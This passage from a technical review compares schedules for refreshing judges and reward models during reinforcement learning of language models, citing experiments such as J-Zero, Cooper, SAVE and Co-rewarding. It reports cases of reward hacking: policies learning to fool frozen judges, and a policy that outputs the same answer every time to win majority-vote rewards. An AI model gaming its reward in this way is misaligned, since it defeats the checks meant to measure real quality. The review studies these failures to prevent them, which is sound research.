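The last row is an upper bound, since a developer who could look up the true quality of any answer wouldn't need a judge. Updating the judge every 10 policy updates closed about half the gap between the co-trained judge and this bound.

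The labelled correction periodically trains the judge on a random 5 percent of outputs, each labelled with its true quality. Sarr found that this correction helped mainly when the judge was also updating slowly.

### Drift and loss of variety

Sarr ran the co-trained version with five random seeds. True quality rose sharply in the first iteration and very little after that. One run settled at a much lower level than the others.

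The policy's outputs also lost nearly all their variety. Sarr measured this with entropy, which is 12 bits if all 4,096 sequences are equally likely and zero if the policy always writes the same one. Entropy fell sharply almost immediately, and by the third iteration the policy was close to deterministic.

A policy in that state has little chance of finding anything better. If it writes one sequence 99.9 percent of the time and spreads the remaining 0.1 percent evenly over the others, it would need about four million samples, on average, to produce any particular one of them.

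The loss of variety also affects the judge, because the judge trains on the policy's outputs. Once the policy generates only a few sequences, the judge gets no new evidence about the rest, but its scores for them can still change because all the scores depend on the same weights.

Sarr argues that slower updates succeed because they give the policy more time to explore before the judge drifts. This explanation can't be complete, because the frozen judge never drifts and its policy still did no better than the co-trained judge's. Some of the benefit presumably came from the changes in the judge.

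Each update may change the judge's ranking enough to move the policy off a sequence it had settled on. Resetting the judge also disturbs the policy, and that raised mean quality to 1.770. However, Sarr describes the resets as unreliable because some runs explored usefully afterwards and others became unstable.

Another possibility is that the updates improved the judge's ranking of the sequences the policy was likely to produce, while its ranking of the others got worse. The overall correlation would not show this. If a judge ranked every sequence correctly except for placing a middling one first, its rank correlation with true quality would be 0.9996, but a policy that maximises its score would produce the middling sequence every time. For the same reason, an anchor set for a real judge should include plenty of answers that the judge scores highly.

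### How much of the gain came from the schedule

Sarr tried intervals of 2, 5 and 10 policy updates, but the write-up gives figures only for 10, which did best. Picking the best of several noisy averages exaggerates the result. If all three intervals were equally good, the best average would be too high by about 0.85 standard errors. The results table omits the spread between runs, so we can't convert this bias into units of quality.

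The interval of 10 was also the longest Sarr tried without a correction, so the best interval could be longer. With the correction, Sarr tried intervals of 1, 10 and 200, and 10 was again the best. That suggests an interval can be too long, but Sarr tried nothing between 10 and 200, so the results don't show where that happens.

The correction's own contribution is less certain. Mean quality was 0.065 higher with it, but Sarr tried two sizes of labelled set as well as three intervals. The comparison is therefore between the best of up to six settings with the correction and the best of three without it, which favours the correction even if it has no effect.

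The one bad run also made the co-trained judge look worse than it usually was. Averaging several judges removed this outlier and brought the mean to 1.747, but according to Sarr it didn't improve on the good runs. If 1.747 is roughly what a normal run achieves, about half of the slower schedule's gain over the co-trained judge comes from avoiding bad runs, and the other half comes from improving on the good ones.

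A larger problem is that a judge updated every 10 steps gets only a tenth as many updates as one updated every step, so the benefit might come from less training rather than from the spacing. To separate the two, Sarr could have given the slow judge ten updates in a row every 10 policy steps, so that both judges got the same number of updates.

Sarr's toy experiment contains no language or prompts, and it covers only one size of output space and one type of network. A language model answers thousands of different prompts, and the variety of its outputs may shrink much more slowly. The experiment does show that a refreshed judge can beat both a frozen and a co-trained one, but its refresh interval of 10 isn't a recommendation for language models.

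### J-Zero's refresh schedule

*J-Zero*, from the Korean university KAIST, trains three models in rounds. The Challenger writes tasks, the Solver answers them, and the Judge scores the answers. In the main experiments, the Challenger and Solver both start as Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training. The Judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters.

The paper describes the Judge as co-evolving with the other two models, but the Judge follows a refresh schedule. In each round, it stays fixed while the Challenger trains for 5 steps and the Solver for 15. The Judge then trains for 8 steps, starting from its current weights.

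Each Solver step uses a batch of 128 tasks, which the optimiser processes 32 at a time, giving four weight updates per step. The Solver takes 15 steps between refreshes, so its weights change 60 times. Each Judge refresh uses 512 preference pairs, at 64 per step. A full run of ten rounds has 150 Solver steps and 80 Judge steps.

The Judge influences the tasks as well as the answers. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers score badly, and a penalty when it writes near-duplicate tasks. If the Judge underrated poems, for example, the Challenger could increase its reward by asking for poems. The Solver then trains on the tasks where the Judge's scores for its answers vary most. These tasks are often at the edge of the Solver's ability, but they could also be ones the Judge scores inconsistently.

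The project's claim to start from "zero data" applies only to the training loop. The Judge begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model already trained on a large set of curated preferences, so the frozen version of J-Zero had a fairly good judge from the start.

### Preference pairs with labels from outside the judge

A judge that labels its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. J-Zero avoids this by labeling one answer as better based on how each was produced. It uses equal numbers of two kinds of answer pairs.

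In a role pair, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task. The Solver's answer counts as the better one because the Solver has trained to answer tasks well, while the Challenger has trained only to write them.

In a decomposition pair, both answers come mainly from the Solver. It writes one by attempting the task directly. For the other, the Challenger splits the task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer is treated as the better one. For a task in the paper that asks for a week's family itinerary in Paris, the Challenger's subtasks were travel from New York, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and document layout.

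Role pairs teach the Judge to recognise answers worse than the Solver's current ones. Decomposition pairs are meant to show the Judge answers better than those, so that it can still tell good answers apart as the Solver improves.

These labels are guesses, so the researchers checked them by asking Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, to choose the better answer in each pair. They showed it the answers in both orders and dropped ties.

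| Kind of pair | Labels Claude agreed with, first round | Later rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | 87.9% | about 66% |
| Decomposition | 21.1% | about 70–80% |

Claude agreed with fewer than half of the decomposition labels in each of the first three rounds. With equal numbers of each kind of label, only about 55 percent of all the labels in the first round were right by this measure, barely better than chance. This rose to around 70 percent in the later rounds.

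The researchers explain the early failures by the Solver's weakness. Splitting up a task helps only if the Solver can reliably do the parts.

They attribute the decline in the role pairs to harder tasks, on which neither model answers well. That's plausible, but hacking could cause a similar decline. If the Solver had learned to write answers that the Judge overrates, Claude would also have preferred the Solver's answers less often. The Solver's steady gains on tasks with known answers make hacking less likely as the main cause.

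The wrong labels are more worrying than random errors, which would partly cancel out, because every decomposition label favours the combined answer. In the early rounds, the Judge was therefore being trained to prefer whatever combined answers have in common, even though Claude rated most of them as worse. If they tended to be longer or more elaborate, the Judge could have become biased towards length or polish.

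The results on RM-Bench suggest that this largely didn't happen. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the better answer has the plainer style, and the Judge's accuracy on them rose from 85.1 to 89.9 percent over the run. On the easy comparisons, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.4 to 96.7 percent. If the Judge had learned to favour polish, its accuracy would have fallen on the hard comparisons and risen on the easy ones.

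Sarr's judge, by contrast, became less accurate even with slow updates, as its correlation with true quality fell from 0.718 to 0.674. The two measures aren't comparable, but the difference in training data could explain why one judge improved and the other got worse. J-Zero's Judge learned from labels that didn't depend on its own scores, and when Sarr corrected his judge with true labels, its correlation rose back to 0.715.

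### Results with and without judge updates

The main comparison is between J-Zero and an otherwise identical version that never updates the Judge. The verifiable score averages results on tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The open-ended score averages results on three benchmarks of writing and general requests, which two other language models graded.

| Version | Verifiable | Open-ended |
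| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Refreshed with role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Refreshed with decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Refreshed with both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Refreshing the Judge added 1.66 points on verifiable tasks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. The frozen judge still provided 82 percent of the improvement over the starting model on verifiable tasks and 60 percent on open-ended ones.

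The smaller gain is probably more trustworthy because it was measured on verifiable tasks, which have definite answers or requirements. The open-ended scores come from other models, and a policy that learns to get high scores from one judge can sometimes get them from others too.

Each kind of pair helped on its own. Decomposition pairs alone did better than role pairs alone, which is surprising given how unreliable the decomposition pairs were in the first three rounds. Perhaps they helped enough in later rounds to outweigh the early damage, or perhaps eight steps at a low learning rate were too few to do much damage.

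The researchers repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Judge. Refreshing raised the verifiable score from 52.06 to 52.62 and the open-ended score from 19.58 to 22.33. Scores rose with refreshing in all four comparisons, which is encouraging, although a gain of 0.56 points could easily be noise.

When frozen, the smaller Judge led to an open-ended score 3.2 points *higher* than the frozen 8-billion-parameter Judge did. So switching to a smaller model from the same family changed the score nearly as much as refreshing the Judge did. The tables give one score per condition, so we can't tell how much of either difference would remain if the runs were repeated.

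The stopping rule adds some uncertainty. The researchers stopped each run when its average score in either domain began to fall, and they reported the last checkpoint before the decline. A run that dipped for one round therefore could not recover. The rule also uses the same benchmarks as the final comparison, which probably makes all the scores a little too high.

J-Zero's advantage may be specific to models without instruction training. When the researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had such training, the full method gained only 1.89 points on verifiable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones. They didn't report a frozen-judge version for this model, so how much refreshing the judge contributed is unknown.

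### Why the frozen run fell behind after round three

The frozen and refreshed runs scored about the same for the first three rounds. The frozen run then levelled off, while the refreshed run kept improving in both domains until it ended after round ten. *The Path Forward* describes a similar limit of three to four rounds in several earlier methods that train models on their own or another model's judgments.

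On the Hugging Face page for *J-Zero*, one of the researchers writes that a frozen judge limits how far the other models can improve. The paper explains the timing the same way, saying that after three rounds the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen Judge could evaluate, so the scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

If that were right, a weaker judge would set a lower limit, but the evidence is mixed. The frozen 3-billion-parameter Judge led to a slightly lower verifiable score than the larger one, but a clearly higher open-ended score.

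The label checks suggest another explanation. Claude also began to agree with most of the decomposition labels in round four. The two runs may have separated then because the refreshes had started to improve the updated Judge, and the frozen Judge may have been no worse than before. If so, better labels in the first three rounds would have produced an earlier gap.

Hacking is a third possibility, because three rounds contain 45 Solver steps and Wang's policies began to fool their frozen judges within 49 steps, though on a different task and with much smaller batches.

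These explanations predict different things about the frozen run. If the Judge had reached its limit, its scores for different answers to the same task should have become more alike. If the Solver was hacking the Judge, the scores should have kept rising while independent graders saw no improvement. If the difference came from better labels, neither change need have occurred. A developer could tell these explanations apart by logging the Judge's scores and having a sample of answers checked independently.

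The answer affects when to refresh the judge. A judge that has reached its limit needs better examples than the policy currently writes, and a hacked judge needs examples of answers that fool it. If early labels are the problem, it would make sense to skip the first few refreshes and start refreshing once the labels pass a check.

### Testing the interval itself

Neither experiment compares refresh intervals in a language model. J-Zero used only one schedule and did not test updating the Judge after every Solver step, so it is good evidence for refreshing the Judge periodically over freezing it, but not over co-training it. Sarr compared a refreshed judge with a co-trained one, but only in the toy world.

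The missing comparison would be fairly simple to run with J-Zero's set-up. A developer could keep the totals at 150 Solver steps and 80 Judge steps and change only how the Judge steps are grouped. The Judge could take one step after about every two Solver steps, 8 after every 15 (as in J-Zero), 16 after every 30, or 40 after every 75. Every version would train the Judge on 5,120 pairs, so unlike in Sarr's experiment, a longer interval would not mean less training.

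Each version would need several runs, since differences of a few points may be noise. The frozen Judge did roughly as well as the updated one for the first 45 Solver steps, so refreshing every 30 steps might work about as well as every 15, with half as many changes of judge.

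## Reward models retrained on fresh labels

J-Zero derives its labels from how each answer was written. Several years earlier, developers were refreshing judges with labels from people, in a process called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). In each round, people compare answers from the latest policy, the developer retrains the reward model on their choices, and the policy trains against the new version. Some newer systems shorten the round to a single policy update, and others replace the people with rules or other models. Comparing these systems helps separate the effect of how often the judge changes from the effect of where its labels come from.

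### Weekly refreshes with human labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic refreshed its reward models about once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the current policies and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The team added these comparisons to all earlier ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing to train the old ones.

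The reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. A policy trained to score highly writes answers in that range, so asking people to compare them provides the missing examples. The team worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, and therefore less informative to compare, so they collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

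The weekly rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to an existing 96,000, so only about 19 percent of the final data came from the refreshed policies.

Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings to check that the benefit didn't come simply from more data. One policy's reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's answers. The other policy's reward model learned from an equally large mixture, a third of which came from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

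This is good evidence that newer answers make better training data. It is weaker evidence for the weekly schedule, because each policy trained against a single fixed reward model. Another third of the mixture came from an intermediate method, in which an early reward model picked the best of several answers.

Meta followed a similar routine for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons of the latest policy's answers to keep the reward model accurate on those answers.

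Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so its test set kept up with the policy. It also scored answers with a second, more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that its main reward models were diverging from human preferences. Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have prevented divergence. But it had also mixed public data into its main reward models, partly to prevent reward hacking, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

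The third version of the policy trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best answers from all earlier versions. A reward model trained only on recent answers runs a similar risk of forgetting.

Older data made up about 80 percent of Anthropic's final mixture, compared with 10 percent in *DeepSeekMath*. The difference may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's reward models started over each time and could learn about old answers only from old data, whereas DeepSeek's continued training from weights that already held some of that knowledge.

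After each reward-model update, the *DeepSeekMath* procedure also copies the policy into the reference model. The reward model and the reference model therefore change together, so an improvement after a refresh could come from either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a later model from the same company, also describes resetting the reference model periodically.

### Four rounds of refreshing under controlled conditions

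In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the main design choices in a simulation. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers and also served as the measure of true quality. In each of the four rounds, they used preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

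| Choice | Options | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data for the reward model | Latest round only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling reduced hacking most |
| Reward given to the policy | Latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Similar results with small reward models; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
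| Starting point of the policy | The original model, a blend, or the previous round's policy | The original model was the most robust |

Fresh labels helped even when the reward model had no more data than before. In the first round, true quality fell below its starting level once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive at that distance, even with a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. The policy restarted from the same point in these runs, so the improvement must have come from the reward model.

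Pooling probably helped mainly by providing more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, and the others had 1,000 each. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all the rounds did only slightly better than one trained on the latest 1,000, so the old answers seem to have helped little beyond adding data.

Replacing a judge with a better one in the middle of a run can't easily repair a policy that has already learned to hack. In the experiments on the policy's starting point, a policy that continued from the previous round hacked its reward model again in the second round. Its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although it had a newly trained reward model each time. Long training had made its answers less varied, which left it less able to find better ones.

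The blend is a soft update that moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained policy once per round. It produced steady improvement but didn't match a full restart, and it couldn't recover the runs with the worst hacking. However, a full restart discards the previous policy's progress each round.

Some hacking remained after four rounds under every set-up, and the gains shrank after the third. The models were also small, and a simulated labeller is probably much more consistent than people. In Anthropic's project, researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons.

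### A new reward model at every step

The fastest schedule updates the judge after every policy step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics. Its reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the question, the known correct answer and the policy's solution as input. Each step updates the policy with GRPO, then trains the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

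The correct solution in each pair comes from the policy, and a rule-based program checks its final answer. In a test on 1,098 solutions, the program was right about 345 of the 360 it accepted, or 96 percent. However, it also rejected 204 correct solutions, more than a quarter of all its rejections, often because it couldn't parse an unusual format. The solutions it rejects would therefore make poor negative examples. Cooper instead has an assistant model rewrite the correct solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and uses the program to check the result.

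The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for policies trained with three kinds of reward.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Rule-based program | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Reward model updated every step | 58.05% | 34.88% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent around step 120, as its rewards neared the maximum of 1, and accuracy ended far lower. The policy hacked this reward model even though the model had access to the correct answer. With Cooper, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

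The frozen run peaked at 58 percent, almost as high as Cooper's final score. A developer who tracked accuracy and stopped before step 120 would have lost very little on this benchmark. Constant updating prevented a collapse but didn't produce a much better policy.

The reward model also didn't drift. Its accuracy on a separate test of checking solutions stayed near 89.7 percent, varying by less than half a point. The labels probably explain this. They depend on known answers and a fixed program, so the reward model's mistakes never enter its training data, and every update trains it towards the same standard. Sarr's co-trained judge, which had no such labels, drifted when updated on the same schedule.

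Cooper's labels prevented hacking, which is a little surprising because the negative examples are not the wrong answers that fooled the reward model. Training on the policy's latest correct solutions may have been enough to make the exploits look unusual by comparison.

Cooper works best on tasks with clear correctness criteria, where developers have the least need for a model judge. The rule-based program alone gave almost the same accuracy, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to extend to tasks without such criteria.

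### Every batch or every 400 batches

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules on general requests. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with labels from a much larger reward model, which Google had trained on real human preferences. Each batch provided 64 comparisons. The schedules were:

- **Offline:** Collect all the comparisons from the starting policy, train one reward model, then train the policy against it.
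- **Periodic:** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, retrain the reward model and policy from their starting weights on all the data so far.
- **Online:** Update both models a little after every batch.

The periodic and online schedules did much better than the offline one with the same number of labels. Equal label counts make this a fairer test of fresh labels than one in which the refreshed judge gets more data. Asghari and colleagues also report that the periodic schedule's advantage grows as the retraining interval shrinks, although frequent retraining from scratch soon takes too much compute.

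A fourth version updated the models after every batch and collected labels on the pairs of answers where the reward model's prediction of the winner was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000. Since 20,000 labels fill only about 312 batches, the periodic schedule would not yet have reached its first refresh. The projected thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels is an extrapolation and much less certain.

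Fresh outside labels were not enough to keep online training stable. Without a further change, the policy's performance collapsed after some number of batches. The fix was an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number ε added to the policy's training signal:

signal = p − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the reward model's probability that an answer beats its rival. If p is 0.7 and ε is zero, the better answer gets 0.2 and the other gets −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they get 0.25 and −0.15. The nudge therefore weakens the push away from answers the policy has just written. That may stop probability from leaking to unrelated, worse answers, a problem that also occurs in DPO.

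The same large reward model supplied the labels and measured the win rates, so a policy that exploited the model's errors would have looked better than it was. The online version also chose its training pairs differently from the periodic one, so the two differed in more than the interval.

### Updates without outside labels

Two other methods from 2026 update the judge on the policy's current answers without human labels or known correct answers. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model labels its own training data at every policy step. The method, SAVE, adds a small component that predicts the average score for a prompt. Answers that score above the prediction become positive examples, and those below it become negative ones. Early in training, SAVE discards answers that score close to the prediction.

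They started from a 3-billion-parameter reward model and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. These results used answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy:

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 76.0% |
| Trained further on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Trained on each group's highest- and lowest-scoring answers | 76.1% |
| Trained with the group's average score as the dividing line | 68.6% |
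| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

The 1.3-point improvement is small but notable because the labels contain no outside information about which answers are good. Training on clear cases may have helped the reward model more consistently apply what it had already learned.

The result depends heavily on details. Replacing SAVE's predicted average with the actual average cut accuracy by 8.7 points, even though SAVE trains its prediction to match that average. Both versions update at every step and use the reward model's own scores.

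The policy results give little support to updating the judge during the run, because the benefit seems to have come from having a better judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen3 policy's length-adjusted win rate was 51.7 percent with the original reward model frozen and 53.3 percent with SAVE updating it. When Wang, Wu and colleagues froze the finished SAVE reward model and trained a new policy against it, the win rate was 54.2 percent. The three setups ranked in the same order for a second, weaker policy.

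*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's weights fixed and revises its instructions instead. Every five policy steps, a language model called the designer examines recent answers and their scores. It can then propose changes to the criteria, to how the judge scores them, or to how the scores are combined. The procedure tests each proposal on the same answers and keeps the current version if none is better.

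| Reward system | Writing | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Original, never revised | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final version, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Revised during training | 57.0 | 65.7 |

These scores are averages from three strong models that were not used in training. Using the final reward system from the start was hardly better than keeping the original. Each revision addresses faults in the policy's current answers, so a system designed for the late policy may train the early one poorly. SAVE's updates improved the reward model more generally, which could explain why its final version worked well with a new policy.

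The check every five steps could leave the judge unchanged, because proposed changes could be rejected. This option also helped, as the role-play score fell by 1.8 points without it.

### Label source compared with interval

| Method | Judge updated | Source of the labels or changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf and colleagues | Every 6,000 policy steps | Larger reward model standing in for people |
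| Asghari and colleagues | Every batch or every 400 | Larger reward model standing in for people |
| Cooper | Every step | Known answers and a rule-based program |
| EvoRS | Every five steps at most | Designer model, with tests on recent answers |
| SAVE | Every step | The reward model's own scores |

The source of the labels explains more of these results than the interval does. Methods with labels from outside the loop beat a fixed judge at intervals ranging from one step to 6,000. With updates at every step, Cooper's reward model stayed stable, but one self-labelling variant lost 7.4 points and drift occurred in Sarr's toy world. The comparison spans different tasks and models, though, and no experiment varied both the source and the interval.

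How a method turns labels into updates can matter as much as where the labels come from. The self-labelling variants had the same label source and interval but very different results, and online training collapsed without the nudge even though it used outside labels.

If the labels come from outside the judge, the best available evidence favours short intervals. More frequent updates don't necessarily require more labels, since the online schedule used the same number as the periodic one and spread them over many small updates. The main reason to wait longer would therefore be the cost of retraining or the time people need to provide labels. If the judge supplies its own labels, a short interval is riskier, because each update can build on the mistakes of the last.

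## Judges copied from the policy

A judge copied from the policy is the closest analogue to a target network. Refreshing it requires no labels, so a developer can do so at any interval. Several experiments compare a frozen copy, a lagging copy and the current policy as the judge.

### One new judge per round

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version of self-judging. As *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop, the model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. The trained model writes and judges the answers in the next round, so the refresh interval is one round.

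Before the first round, the model trains on examples of good answers and good judgments. Later rounds add no other outside information about quality.

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran this loop for four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs independently. The gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers, and the researchers prove that its update shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the answers converge.

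A different refresh schedule might not help much, because the gap shrinks when the policy's own answers become alike. The proposed remedy keeps the judge's schedule and changes the answers. It takes the rejected answer from the starting model if that model wrote the worst one, and it looks for better chosen answers from a temporary model trained one round ahead. With the same amount of computation, it won 29.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7 percent for the original loop. This result is good evidence for keeping old answers, but it doesn't test keeping old judges, because the current model did the scoring in both versions.

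### A fixed and a moving self-judge

Stranges and Yang compared two judges, the frozen starting model and the current policy, when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an online form of DPO. The judge wrote a critique of what each answer was missing, and the score measured how similar the answer and the critique were in meaning.

GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model with the starting model on 1,000 prompts. The model trained with the fixed judge won 52.0 percent, and the one trained with the moving judge won 51.3 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a gap of 0.7 points is well within the noise. Detecting a true difference of that size would take roughly 41,000 prompts per model.

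Choosing the preferred answer at random gave a win rate of 49.9 percent, so it isn't clear that the policy learned anything from either judge. The DPO loss, which starts at 0.693, fell by only 0.0059 with the fixed judge and 0.0033 with the moving one. If the policy hardly changed, the moving judge hardly changed either, and the experiment was a weak test of the prediction that a moving judge would be less stable.

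### Voting with a slowly moving copy

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a much more informative comparison. Its method, Co-rewarding-II, trains a model on mathematics problems without using the known answers. For each problem, a lagging copy of the policy writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer among them becomes the label. The policy also writes eight solutions, and each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the policy.

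Because the copy votes on answers instead of grading text, a solution can't earn a reward by sounding convincing. Voting can also produce labels that are better than a typical answer. If the copy gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, the vote usually picks the right one. But the method needs short answers that a program can compare, which excludes essays and advice.

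The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 problems. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | | | |
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.82 | 20.93 |
| Current policy | 78.6 | 91.66 | 50.00 |
| Frozen copy | 78.0 | 88.40 | 51.66 |
| EMA copy | 80.6 | 94.01 | 54.37 |
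| Known answers | 86.6 | 87.19 | 61.75 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct** | | | |
| Before training | 39.2 | 65.73 | 10.54 |
| Current policy | 42.8 | 70.96 | 17.62 |
| Frozen copy | 45.0 | 76.72 | 17.92 |
| EMA copy | 49.8 | 78.62 | 19.73 |
| Known answers | 49.4 | 78.17 | 25.90 |

The EMA copy beat the frozen copy in all six comparisons, and again in all six when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained the same models on a different problem set, MATH. Some of the margins are small (the 2.6-point margin for Qwen on MATH500 amounts to 13 problems), but chance is unlikely to explain them all because the results are so consistent.

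A model that solves 72 percent of the harder MATH500 problems should not fail 72 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Much of Qwen's gain on GSM8K therefore probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, which would also explain how voting could beat training on the known answers there.

#### How the current policy collapsed

The table makes the current policy look like a better source of labels than it was. During training, the accuracy of its labels rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. The table's scores presumably predate this collapse, because a collapsed policy could hardly have scored 91.66 percent on GSM8K.

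The policy had learned to earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time. In one example, it correctly calculated 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer. If all eight solutions end in 0, the vote makes 0 the label, and every solution is marked correct.

The accuracy of the frozen copy's labels stayed about the same throughout, while that of the EMA copy's labels improved, as the argument for a lagging judge predicts. The EMA copy picked up the policy's improvements without collapsing along with it.

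Besides lag, the versions differ in which solutions vote on the label. When the current policy supplies the labels, each solution votes on the label that determines its own reward. With a separate copy, the solutions that vote are not the ones being rewarded. Co-rewarding-I, another method in the same paper, helps separate the effect of this difference from the effect of lag. It takes the label from the current policy's solutions to a reworded version of the problem. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO-14k, so without a lagging copy, using separate solutions was not always enough to prevent collapse.

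Some of the EMA copy's advantage over the frozen one may come from a moving KL reference rather than better labels. Co-rewarding-II also uses this copy as the reference model for the KL penalty, so updating the copy moves the reference too. Zhang and Ba found that moving the reference alone raised accuracy with the same penalty strength, 0.001.

#### How far the copy moved

The weight on the old copy, η, starts at about 0.99 and rises along a cosine curve to almost 1, so the copy follows the policy fairly quickly at first and hardly changes by the end. If the copy was updated once per step, its starting parameters still made up 20 to 23 percent of it at the end of the DAPO-14k runs, which lasted 300 to 330 steps, and 34 to 43 percent at the end of the shorter MATH runs, which lasted 170 to 220 steps.

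The final copy was also older than these percentages suggest. In a 300-step run, policies from the last 100 steps make up only about 8 percent of it, and the policies it combines are about 210 steps old on average. A frozen copy would be 300 steps old, so the most successful version was closer in age to the frozen copy than to the current policy. Most of its updating took place in the first half of the run.

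### Giving the copy a minority of the votes

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *M-GRPO* that a lagging copy can help even if it supplies only some of the votes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH problems without the known answers. By default, the current policy generated 24 solutions per problem and an EMA copy generated 8, and all 32 counted as votes on the label.

When the current policy supplied every vote, accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 79.2 percent and ended at 47.5 percent. With the EMA copy and a filter that removed unusually overconfident solutions, it ended at 79.75 percent. Most of the improvement seems to come from the copy, since what appears to be the same method without the filter ended at 79.7 percent.

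Final accuracy with the copy was about the same as peak accuracy without it, so the gain on this benchmark was in stability. A developer could get almost the same model without the copy by stopping training at the peak, but finding the peak requires problems with known answers.

Adding votes from the current policy was a poor substitute. Raising the number of solutions from 16 to 64 improved the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

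It is a little surprising that a quarter of the votes was enough, because the copy's votes can't change the result when all 24 of the policy's solutions agree on a wrong answer. They can change it only when the policy's solutions still disagree, so the copy may have worked by keeping the policy from becoming unanimous. The experiment didn't include a frozen copy, so it can't show whether the copy needed to be updated.

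### Training the writer and the judge together

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has no lag between the policy and the judge. One model writes the answers and judges them, and every update trains it in both roles. It writes four answers to each prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, swapping the order of the answers in half of the judgments. An answer's reward is based on the share of comparisons it wins, with an adjustment for length.

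The judgments earn rewards too. A judgment gets +1 if its winner ranks above its loser in the overall ranking, −1 if the winner ranks below, and 0 if they tie. The overall ranking comes from the same judgments, so this reward measures how consistent the judge is with itself.

The length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4 to 59.9 percent within a few dozen steps. The self-rewarding loop, run without its usual training on example judgments, reached 51.3 percent from the same starting model. A self-judge that changes at every step can therefore be useful, at least briefly.

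Rewarding consistency can improve a judge that is right on average but erratic, but it doesn't correct a systematic bias. A judge that always picks the answer with the more confident summary would produce a perfectly consistent ranking and earn the highest possible reward. A few dozen steps may also be too few for such a bias to do much damage, since some of Wang's policies needed over 40 steps to start fooling a frozen judge.

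### Self-teachers that see the solution

The most detailed comparisons of update schedules come from self-distillation, in which a copy of the policy acts as its teacher. The teacher receives the policy's answer and extra information, such as a correct solution. It predicts the next token at each position in the answer, and training moves the policy's predictions towards the teacher's.

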